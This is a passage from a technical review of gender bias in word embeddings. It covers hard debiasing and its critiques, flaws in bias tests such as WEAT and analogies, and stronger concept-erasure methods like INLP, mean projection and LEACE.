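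For the clustering test, they took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words and divided them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups items so that each lies close to its group's centre. They gave the algorithm no information about gender, then checked how well the clusters matched the words' original bias.

Another test correlated each word's original bias with the percentage of its nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased. A repeat of the test used the list of professions from the debiasing papers.

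For the last test, they took the 5,000 most biased words, half male and half female, and trained a support vector machine on a balanced random sample of 1,000 to predict each word's gender from its vector. This version of the classifier can draw a curved boundary between the two groups. They tested it on the other 4,000 words.

| Test | Google News vectors | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
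|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows, so most of the information remains, though the losses are not trivial. The classifier misclassified about 445 words after hard debiasing, up from 70 before. For professions, the neighbours accounted for 56% of the variation in original bias before hard debiasing and 37% after it, based on the squared correlations.

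Which method hides more bias depends on the test. GN-GloVe breaks up the clusters more than hard debiasing does, but the classifier predicts the labels more accurately on GN-GloVe. This is possible because k-means finds only the main division among the words, while a trained classifier can use any pattern that predicts the labels. The classifier may also have used some of the gender information that GN-GloVe stores in its reserved coordinate. Gonen and Goldberg do not specify whether they dropped that coordinate before testing.

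They also repeated Caliskan and colleagues' three gender tests, but used first names in all of them because debiasing handles words such as "she" and "brother" well. The table shows the p-values after debiasing.

| Test with male and female names | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

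A p-value of 0.00016 means that only two of the 12,870 possible divisions of the target words gave a result at least as strong. The associations with names clearly survive, although the one involving science and arts is barely significant after hard debiasing. These p-values do not show how much debiasing weakened the associations, because the paper gives no effect sizes and no figures for the original vectors.

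### Would removing more directions help?

A defender of projection could reply that the gender direction was too narrow. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) suggest that the clusters may survive because Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the direction with only a handful of word pairs.

But in the June 2026 study by Kresin and colleagues, WEAT associations persisted even as the researchers removed more directions, although removing the first had nearly eliminated direct bias. When they removed each principal component separately, only the first removal had much effect on direct bias, and none had a strong effect on WEAT associations, although the first ten components together account for more than 93% of the variation between the gendered pairs. The stereotyped associations are therefore not concentrated in any one of these components.

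Removing more components also distorted meaning. The best evidence is that words lost their old neighbours. How far the vectors moved is weaker evidence, because they are bound to move further with every removal. No single number of components was best for every measure and embedding.

These results support Gonen and Goldberg's claim that a small projection is not enough. They don't show how strong the remaining associations are, because the study reports its curves on a relative scale. The study also doesn't compare the damage with what removing the same number of random directions would cause.

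### Why hidden bias could matter

Gonen and Goldberg dismissed stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and worried more about programs that screen résumés. Suppose a company trains such a program on its past decisions, which favoured men. The program isn't given applicants' gender, but it learns that résumés mentioning softball were less successful. Since the vector for "softball" lies near those of other words common on women's résumés, the program also marks down résumés containing those words, even words that weren't in the résumés it was trained on. Making "softball" equally similar to "she" and "he" doesn't prevent this, because the program never compares it with either word.

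Their classifier test imitates this kind of generalisation from some stereotyped words to others. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested the idea on real applications. They started with 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms and paired men with women who had similar experience, degrees, fields of study and skills, which left 348,000. They then removed names, explicitly gendered words and hobbies, and measured how well a program could still tell men's résumés from women's, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

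A large neural network scored 0.82, relying partly on verbs such as "competed" and "founded" for men, and "volunteered" and "organized" for women. A simpler program scored 0.68 with standard word2vec vectors and 0.67 with hard-debiased ones. Hard debiasing therefore hid almost none of the gender information in these résumés, although the standard vectors had conveyed only a moderate amount.

Parasurama and Sedoc point out that a model able to recognise gender discriminates only if the hiring decisions used to train it are also biased. They cite a screening tool at Amazon that reportedly learned from past hiring to rate men's résumés higher, partly by favouring words that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

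The concern also applies to current systems. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 4,100 artificial résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies they listed. The models inferred gender from these details with F-scores of 0.911 to 0.980. When the models scored the résumés, male versions ranked above female ones in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight. In head-to-head comparisons, however, female versions did better among Indian and Malay candidates. The details were deliberately stereotypical ("building custom PCs", "baking pastries"), so the experiment shows that models can react to such cues, but it doesn't measure how often the cues harm real applicants.

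Removing the gender direction can still help a system that compares neutral words with gendered ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe, it scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fitted occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. The gap fell to 20.5 points with GN-GloVe and 15.7 with hard debiasing.

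### How much of the clustering is ordinary meaning?

The most serious reply to Gonen and Goldberg is that words can cluster because they share a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already given the example of "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean strongly male in the embedding but would be similar even without gender stereotypes. A stated aim of hard debiasing was to preserve such links, including those among words about fashion or football.

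The word lists used in the clustering test make this reply plausible. The male-biased words include "rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery", while the female-biased ones include "petite", "bra", "breastfeeding", "sew" and "diets". A program that separated sport from clothing and family life would match the original bias well, even if it had learned from text that never mentioned men or women. Some words, such as "mums", are gendered by definition but were missing from the lists of words to exclude.

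The same applies to the classifier. Someone who knew only what the words mean could guess that "rookie" came from the male list and "bra" from the female one, so any embedding that records meaning will let a program do the same. Reducing the classifier's accuracy to 50% would require destroying much of what makes the vectors useful. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, make this point about clustering tests in general. It is unclear how far apart stereotyped words should be, because people's stereotypes about a word are partly predictable from its ordinary meaning.

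Gonen herself later accepted a version of this. In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues write that "engineer" and "car" may each have a stereotyped association with men, but that the link between the two words has little to do with gender and should stay.

This reply weakens the claim that 92.5% or 88.88% measures how much *bias* remains, but it has less force against the argument about résumés. A screening program that marks down every word near "softball" will disadvantage women whether those words are close because of gender or because of a shared topic. If the cause is a shared topic, though, the remedy may be to change the hiring data or the screening program, since word vectors should relate sports terms to one another.

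### What a control would need

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary gender while keeping topic fixed. Gonen and Goldberg's test divides the words at random, so the 1,000 training words and the 4,000 test words can both include sports terms, and the classifier can succeed by learning that sports terms are male. One stricter test would divide the words by topic, for example by training the classifier on sport and fashion words and testing it on medical words. If it could still predict which medical words had leaned male, the vectors would have to contain some sign of gender that does not depend on topic.

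Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead changed the text, swapping gendered words and first names in a randomly chosen half of the documents before training new vectors. A document about football is still about football after "he" becomes "she" and "John" becomes a woman's name, so clusters based purely on topic should survive. The researchers clustered the 1,000 words that were most biased before the swap and scored the result from 0, when the clusters are unrelated to gender, to 1, when they match it perfectly. The score fell by 58% to 0.420 on newspaper text, and by 39% to 0.609 on Wikipedia. A version of hard debiasing that also equalised thousands of names lowered it by only 11% and 1% respectively.

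This suggests that gendered contexts caused some of the clustering and that hard debiasing missed much of their effect. However, the scores make the change look larger than it is. If the misplaced words are divided evenly between the clusters, 0.420 corresponds to an accuracy of about 86% and 0.609 to about 92%, which is almost the figure Gonen and Goldberg cited against hard debiasing. The paper also doesn't mention excluding names and other gendered words from the 1,000. If many were included, the comparison favours swapping, because swapping changes those words directly, while hard debiasing is designed to keep their gender.

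A classifier still recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia vectors after the swap. A perfect swap would have left only topic for the classifier to use, but some gendered words, such as "uterus", have no counterpart, so the figure also reflects gender information that the swap missed.

Invented words avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides what they have in common. George and colleagues made up 20 adjectives and 20 nouns, and labeled half of each feminine and the other half masculine. They then added 32,000 sentences such as "she is a(n) [adjective] [noun]" to 3 million real ones. The table shows how often each combination appeared.

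| Adjective and noun | With "she" | With "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Both feminine | 90 | 10 |
| One of each | 30 | 30 |
| Both masculine | 10 | 90 |

In the sentences with "she", feminine nouns are three times as common as masculine ones, whether the adjective before them is feminine (90 to 30) or masculine (30 to 10). The adjective therefore doesn't help predict the noun once the pronoun is known. The same is true of the sentences with "he". But when the two sets of sentences are combined, matching words appear in the same sentence 100 times and mismatched words 60 times. Gender is the only reason for the difference, because the invented words have no topic in common.

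In GloVe vectors trained on this text, feminine adjectives were much closer to feminine nouns, and masculine adjectives to masculine nouns, with a WEAT effect size of 1.998 out of a possible 2. So gender alone can produce very strong associations between words that are not themselves gendered. George and colleagues' own method, which corrects the word counts before training, reduced the effect only to 1.41. They did not try hard debiasing on the invented words. If it left matching adjectives and nouns close together, shared topic could not explain why.

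## What projection provably removes, and how far the bias tests can be trusted

Tests on finished vectors can't settle whether hard debiasing works unless people agree on what makes a vector unbiased. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed an exact definition based on the text the vectors are learned from, and proved that projection satisfies it under certain conditions. They also argued that WEAT, which Gonen and Goldberg had used alongside their own tests, overestimates bias.

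### The Debiasing Theorem

Skip-gram and GloVe learn two vectors for every word. People normally keep only the word vector. The other, the context vector, represents the word when it appears as a neighbour of another word. Training adjusts both so that the dot product of one word's vector with another's context vector comes close to a number computed from the text. For skip-gram, this number is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, less a constant:

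PMI(w, x) = log [ p(w, x) / ( p(w) p(x) ) ]

Here p(w, x) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and p(w) and p(x) are their separate probabilities. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. GloVe uses the logarithm of the number of times they occur together.

Imagine a table M of these numbers, with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a set S of word pairs if

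M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S

"Door" is unbiased with respect to "male" and "female" if its entries for those two words are equal. The definition treats "queen" and "nurse" alike, so a person still has to decide which words should lose their gender.

The theorem concerns the span of the pair differences, which is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of them. If a program removes the part of w that lies in this span, the table rebuilt from the new vector is unbiased with respect to S.

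The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce M exactly, so M(w, x) is the dot product of w with x_c, the context vector of x. Then w is unbiased when w · (x_c − y_c) = 0. The proof also assumes that every context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector. Then x_c − y_c = λ(x − y), and w is unbiased when w · (x − y) = 0. Projection leaves w at right angles to every difference x − y in S, so this dot product is zero.

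Hard debiasing, as Bolukbasi and colleagues published it, does not satisfy all the conditions.

| Condition of the theorem | Hard debiasing as published |
|---|---|
| The vectors reproduce M without error | With 300 numbers per word, they do so only approximately |
| Every context vector is the same multiple of its word vector | The method doesn't check this |
| The vectors keep their original lengths | The program scales them to length 1 |
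| The program removes the whole span of the pair differences | The program removes a single direction |

Scaling vectors to unit length matters because it can change the direction of the difference between them. If x is (2, 0) and y is (0, 1), their difference is (2, −1) before scaling and (1, −1) after. The word vector (1, 1) is at right angles to the difference after scaling, so a program that scales first would leave it unchanged. But its dot products with the original x and y are 2 and 1, so it is biased under the theorem's definition.

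Equalising already gave a similar guarantee for the listed pairs. The theorem adds that, under its conditions, projection gives the same result as training on text that is unbiased with respect to the chosen pairs.

### How far the theorem and the critique conflict

If S contains only "man" and "woman", the theorem doesn't cover "policeman" and "policewoman", whose difference may point in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore warn that removing a limited set of pair differences doesn't erase every trace of gender, and suggest this may be why the clusters remain.

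A longer list of pairs would probably close only part of the gap. The theorem's definition of bias depends on a word's entries for gendered words, such as "nurse" with "she", while the clusters also depend on its entries for the rest of the vocabulary. If every invented word in the experiment by George and colleagues had equal entries for "she" and "he", matching adjectives and nouns would still occur together more often than mismatched ones. Vectors trained on that table would be unbiased by the theorem's definition, but the feminine adjectives would still lie closer to the feminine nouns.

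The theorem and the critique can therefore both be right, because they define "unbiased" differently. The theorem's definition suits a program that compares "nurse" with "she" and "he". It is of little use for a résumé screener that learns from similarities between neutral words, the case that worried Gonen and Goldberg.

### How word frequency affects WEAT

WEAT uses cosines, which divide each dot product by the lengths of both vectors, and a vector's length depends on how common its word is. With x and y as before, the word w = (1, 2) has a dot product of 2 with each, so it is unbiased by the theorem's definition. But its cosine is 0.45 with x and 0.89 with y, so WEAT would record a strong association with y. Under the theorem's conditions, an unbiased word has equal cosines with x and y only if they are equally frequent or both dot products are zero.

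Ethayarajh and colleagues expected this to cause little trouble in tests of gender, because paired words such as "man" and "woman" appear about equally often in most texts. But the pronouns "he" and "she" do not. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted "he" 11.8 million times in English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times.

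To test whether frequency alone can produce a bias score, they put all the words of Wikipedia in random order and trained new vectors, repeating this five times. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so no stereotype can remain. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times still leaned strongly male on average, in both skip-gram and GloVe vectors. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. A measure computed directly from the counts, the logarithm of how much more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male ones, leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

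This distorts a full WEAT less than it distorts the score of a single word. WEAT subtracts the average score of one target set from that of the other, so a shift that affects both sets equally cancels out. The test can still mislead when it compares common words with rare ones.

### How "door" becomes male or female

Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that the effect size is meaningless when each set contains one word. Call the association scores of the two target words s₁ and s₂. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

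d = (s₁ − s₂) / ( |s₁ − s₂| / 2 ) = ±2

This is the largest value the measure allows, however small the distance. The p-value is no more informative, because two words can be divided in only two ways, so p must be 0 or 0.5. The table shows the results for the target words "door" and "curtain".

| Attribute words A and B | Test statistic | Effect size | p | Apparent result for "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
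| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | More male than "curtain" |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | More female than "curtain" |

The second result is inconclusive only because of the order of the words. The test is one-sided, so listing "boyish" first would change the statistic to 0.042 and p to 0, and the test would again classify "door" as male.

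Caliskan and colleagues' gender tests used larger word sets, so neither problem applies to them. But dividing by the standard deviation still discards the size of the association. A high effect size shows that two sets of words separate cleanly, but the distance between them may be tiny.

WEAT can miss bias as well as overestimate it, so Ethayarajh and colleagues went too far in concluding that it systematically overestimates bias. *The SAME score* (2022) proves that the effect size can be zero even when the words have gender associations. For example, if "secretary" and "engineer" leaned equally towards "she", comparing them would not reveal that association.

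The significance test also hides how much the cosines vary, because WEAT averages many cosines into one score per word and then treats the averages as raw data. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023), simulated data without any bias often produced results similar to those in published studies. The same problem affects MAC, the average distance that Manzini and colleagues used. When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added neutral words as a control and modelled the individual distances, they found fairly small differences between stereotyped and neutral words, with wide margins of uncertainty.

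*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, August 2026) tested how far WEAT results depend on the overall shape of the embedding. Vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and those directions dominate the cosines. The researchers whitened the embeddings, centring the vectors and rescaling the space so that they varied about equally in every direction. They then ran Caliskan and colleagues' ten tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

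In the word2vec vectors, whitening hardly changed the association of names with career and family, which went from an effect size of 1.89 to 1.81. The associations of gender with mathematics versus arts and with science versus arts were no longer significant. None of the gender results in GloVe gained or lost significance. The associations lost in word2vec therefore depend on a technical choice that most studies never mention. This doesn't prove that they were false, since whitening also slightly lowered word2vec's scores on two of three tests of word and sentence similarity.

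### RIPA and the amplification of stereotypes

As a replacement for WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

RIPA(w) = w · g

Here g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, while w keeps its original length. For skip-gram vectors that meet the theorem's conditions, with a gender direction defined by one pair (x, y), RIPA equals

constant × log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

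where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. The constant depends on the pair but not on w. One can therefore work out from the text what a word's RIPA should be and compare it with the actual value, to see whether training has added to the association.

Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. The table shows the average size of the association, ignoring its direction.

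| Type of word | Number of words | Expected from the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Other words, drawn at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training nearly doubled the association for stereotyped words but left the average for other words almost unchanged. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors, where negative values are female. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to shared contexts: "nurse" moves towards the female words because it appears near many of the same words as they do, as well as near them. Some stereotyped words didn't follow the pattern. "Doctor", for example, leaned slightly female in the text and less so in the vectors.

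The expected values rely on estimated constants, so the exact amount of amplification is uncertain. The contrast between the three groups is more reliable, because an error in the constants would affect them all similarly. But the choice of words may explain some of this contrast. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in another embedding, so they were already known to look strongly gendered as vectors.

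RIPA also exposed a weakness in how hard debiasing decides which words to change. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a classifier to produce a list of gendered words, which includes "wolf cub" but not "godfather". With that list, debiasing preserved only 16.5% of the appropriate strongly gendered analogies, but 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the projection but replaced the list with a rule. They computed a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife", and debiased a word only if its component along that direction was larger than along the gender direction. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The test favours their rule because it was derived from stereotyped analogies of the same kind, but the gap is large enough to suggest that choosing the words matters as much as the projection.

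### Analogies that rule out the unbiased answer

The best-known evidence of bias in word vectors is that they complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the usual software could not have returned "computer programmer", because it excludes every word in the question from its answers. They removed this restriction and reran the analogy.

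| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |

The vectors could still be biased. Without the ban on returning input words, the same method also answers "man is to king as woman is to …" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The step from "man" to "woman" is usually so short that adding it to a word, here "king", gives a point still closest to that word. Allowing the input words as answers therefore hides real gender differences, but excluding them forces the program to name another word even when there is no difference to find. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases and object only to using analogies as the test.

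Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, argue that "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" returns "homemaker" simply because "homemaker" is close to "computer programmer". The two terms have a cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs. In the same paper, "man is to apple as woman is to …" returns "apples". Of 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals, 22% could be completed in this way, using the difference between "man" and "woman" to get from the first word to the second. Closeness explains why "homemaker" was a candidate, but not why it ranked above the other neighbours of "computer programmer". Reversing "man" and "woman" in the analogy would help to show whether gender played a part.

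The crowd test by Bolukbasi and colleagues relied instead on their search for whole pairs of words. The search ranks pairs by direction, so closeness alone can't put a pair at the top. But it never pairs a word with itself, and its answers depend on the settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to …", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the published settings, "nurse" with a smaller vocabulary and "gynecologist" with a larger one. "Gynecologist" may reflect the gender of the patients rather than that of the doctors.

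Researchers can also choose which answers to report. The title of Manzini and colleagues' paper, *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, comes from a question they accidentally asked the wrong way round. The program completed "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to …" with "police". They corrected the mistake in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce one answer from the final version, it ranked, on average, about 7,000th among the program's suggestions.

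### The choice of seed words

Every test described so far starts from seed words, which a researcher picks to stand for a group or an idea. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 influential papers. Some sets contain the stereotypes they are meant to measure. One set for domestic work includes "mom", and one for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". A set of black surnames and a set of white surnames both include "Harris" and "Robinson", so they can hardly distinguish the groups.

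Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They measured how close several published sets of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words. Whether reviews of romances differed clearly from reviews of history and biography depended on the set of female words. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and reproduced most of the findings.

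How the words are paired also matters. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues again had one dominant direction. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "she" might be paired with "John", no single direction dominated. This supports the idea of a gender direction, provided that the words in each pair differ in little except gender. Well-matched pairs are harder to find for other groups.

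RIPA results also depend on which word pair is used to define gender. When Zhang and colleagues replaced "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen", 91 of 320 occupations switched from male to female or the reverse, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that this change would make almost no difference. "Surgeon" is male when measured with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the occupations kept the same direction across all ten pairs, with either RIPA or cosines. For Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour-based measure, the share was below 15%.

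Averaging over many gender pairs gives steadier results. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021), scores were generally consistent across 23 gender pairs taken together, and across 32 training runs that differed only in their random starting points. The cosine score, RIPA and the neighbour measure did not agree well by the study's main statistic, although their scores for individual words correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. This suggests that they rank words similarly but differ in how much gender bias they assign to each word.

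### Which claims survive

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main technical claim is that a neutralised word is equally similar to both members of an equalised pair. This can be proved algebraically, so it needs no bias test. Their before-and-after comparison of analogies is also still somewhat informative. The software excluded "doctor" both times, so the change from "nurse" to "physician" must come from debiasing. The "homemaker" example is much weaker evidence, and claims about a single occupation are also much weaker when they rest on one pair of gendered words.

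The claim that word vectors contain gender stereotypes is still well supported. Caliskan and colleagues' occupation scores correlated closely with the share of women in each job, and a frequency effect that shifted every score by the same amount would not change that correlation. Their result for names, career and family appears in several embeddings and remains after whitening. Their results for mathematics and science are less secure.

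Gonen and Goldberg's cluster and classifier results don't rely on analogies or WEAT, but they label words as male or female by their projection onto the difference between "he" and "she". They use only the most extreme words, so a different pair is less likely to reverse the labels. Frequency is a greater concern for GloVe, where Valentini and colleagues found that common words lean male and rarer ones female. Part of a classifier's accuracy on GN-GloVe could come from telling common words from rare ones. Frequency is less likely to explain its accuracy after hard debiasing, because in the Google News vectors only the 100 or so most common words showed a large shift. Gonen and Goldberg's p-values for names deserve less weight, especially the borderline one for science and arts.

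More reliable scores would still not show how much of the clustering comes from gender and how much from topic. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that cosine similarity mixes the social concept a researcher wants to measure with topic, style and other features of the text. It recommends checking that a score still follows the intended concept when those other features vary.

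## Whether stronger erasure can remove what projection leaves

Hard debiasing removes one direction, defined by ten pairs of words. Gonen and Goldberg found that clustering and trained classifiers could still recover the stereotypes afterwards, but a more thorough method might remove those traces too. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, presents one that uses a classifier to search the vectors for gender and removes each direction the classifier finds.

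### Removing one direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) starts from labelled vectors, such as words marked as leaning male or female, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels. With two groups, the classifier amounts to a single vector w, and its answer depends only on how far each word lies along w. INLP removes every word's component along w, just as neutralising removes a neutral word's component along the gender direction. This projects the words into the "nullspace" of w, the set of vectors with no component along w, where the classifier gives every word the same answer. A new classifier may still find gender along another direction, so INLP trains one on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Each round leaves the vectors with one fewer dimension.

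Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They labeled words by their projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", using the 7,500 most male-leaning, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. They then repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The cluster score in the table is 0% when the clusters are unrelated to gender and 100% when they match it perfectly.

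| Test | Before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Match between clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation of professions' bias with their neighbours' | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The clusters, which had largely survived hard debiasing, disappeared, and the WEAT associations between names and careers, mathematics or science were no longer significant. The neighbours changed much less. They had accounted for 73% of the variation in the professions' original bias, and still accounted for 54%. Some of the remaining 54% may reflect ordinary meaning, because "chemist" will stay near other scientific words that used to lean male.

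The curved-boundary classifier from Gonen and Goldberg's test now did no better than guessing, but a small neural network still identified a word's gender 85.0% of the time. Anyone who used only the first classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether learning the directions from data helps. A linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% of the time when they instead removed the differences within ten hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he". The hand-picked pairs therefore miss much of what a linear classifier can use.

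In a second experiment, a program predicted which of 28 professions a person had from a short biography, using a dataset of 393,423 biographies. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues measured the gap between how often the program was correct for women and for men. The table gives the typical size of this gap for three ways of turning a biography into numbers: word counts, FastText word vectors, and the language model BERT.

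| Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

INLP cut the gaps by 39% to 52%, while accuracy fell by five or six points with FastText and BERT. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. They did this because linear classifiers can fail to detect gender across a whole collection but still detect it among the nurses' biographies alone.

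### One projection between the averages

INLP may need many rounds because its classifier, a support vector machine, sets its boundary mainly by the words closest to it, so the boundary poorly reflects where the groups lie. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed removing the direction from one group's average vector to the other's. This single step, called mean projection, makes the two averages coincide.

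On the same word vectors, mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on male and female words to 50.6%. INLP took 14 rounds to do as well. The neural network recovered gender 81.6% of the time after mean projection, slightly less often than after 35 rounds of INLP. Mean projection also disturbed the vocabulary less. When the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words were compared, it had changed 8 of the 120, while INLP had changed 43.

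INLP still did better than mean projection on two measures. It raised agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, compared with 0.385 for mean projection. It also left smaller WEAT associations on two of three tests. To test whether INLP's extra rounds were removing subtler traces of gender, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced them with projections along random directions and repeated the experiment 500 times.

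Mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average similarity score of 0.478, close to INLP's. Even 35 random projections with no gender step reached 0.447. Random projections after mean projection also lowered the WEAT scores about as far as INLP did on one test and nearly as far on another. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to help by reducing the number of dimensions rather than by finding more gender information.

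For the biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate projection for each of the 28 professions. With BERT, this gave an accuracy of 75.2% and a gap of 0.083, while their own run of INLP, with 300 rounds, gave 74.7% and 0.065.

### What linear guardedness guarantees

Vectors are linearly guarded against an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute does better than the best constant guess. Ravfogel and colleagues compared predictors by accuracy, while later work compares them by the loss minimized in training, provided that loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

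Under the later definition, vectors are linearly guarded exactly when the groups have the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor gives each vector x a score a · x + c, so groups with the same average vector also have the same average score. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is never smaller than the loss at its average score. A constant guess of that average score therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

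Many different erasers can make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does so while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^(−½) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. From right to left, the formula subtracts μ from x and multiplies the result by Σ^(−½), which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. P then extracts the component that separates the group averages in the rescaled space. Multiplying by Σ^½ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

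With two groups whose averages differ by δ, this becomes

r(x) = x − δ × [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ] / [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ]

LEACE thus subtracts a multiple of δ from each vector, as mean projection does, but calculates the multiple differently. Suppose that two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, and that δ is (2, 1). For a vector that lies (2, 0) from the overall average, mean projection subtracts 0.8 δ and LEACE subtracts 0.5 δ. LEACE moves some other vectors further than mean projection does, but its average squared change is 2.5, compared with 3.4 for mean projection.

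This advantage often makes no difference in practice. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that two projections that erase the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained without a penalty on large weights. Mean projection and LEACE both reduce δ to zero. A reversible linear map relates their outputs, and the retrained classifier can compensate for it.

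The choice does matter if the classifier stays fixed or its training includes such a penalty. For these cases, Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE, which makes the groups' averages equal while preserving the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label. They tested it by retraining a classifier, with a penalty, to recognise professors from biographies. SPLICE kept more accuracy than LEACE as they strengthened the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data.

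### Equal averages can hide an obvious difference

Suppose that, on some coordinate, one group's values are −1 and 1 equally often, and the other group's are −3 and 3 equally often. Both groups average zero, so they are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. If the groups are the same size, logistic regression would give every value a probability of one half of belonging to either group. But the group can always be identified by squaring the value, which gives 1 for the first group and 9 for the second. A neural network can also identify the group from the absolute value, which it can compute by adding the outputs of two hidden units, one active for positive values and one for negative values.

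The guarantee also doesn't cover every rule with a straight boundary. Assigning values above 2 to the second group and all others to the first is right 75% of the time. Training with a convex loss won't produce this rule, because the loss penalizes its errors at −3 too heavily. Differences of this kind, spread over many coordinates, would explain how a neural network can recover gender from vectors when a linear classifier can't.

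### Matching whole distributions

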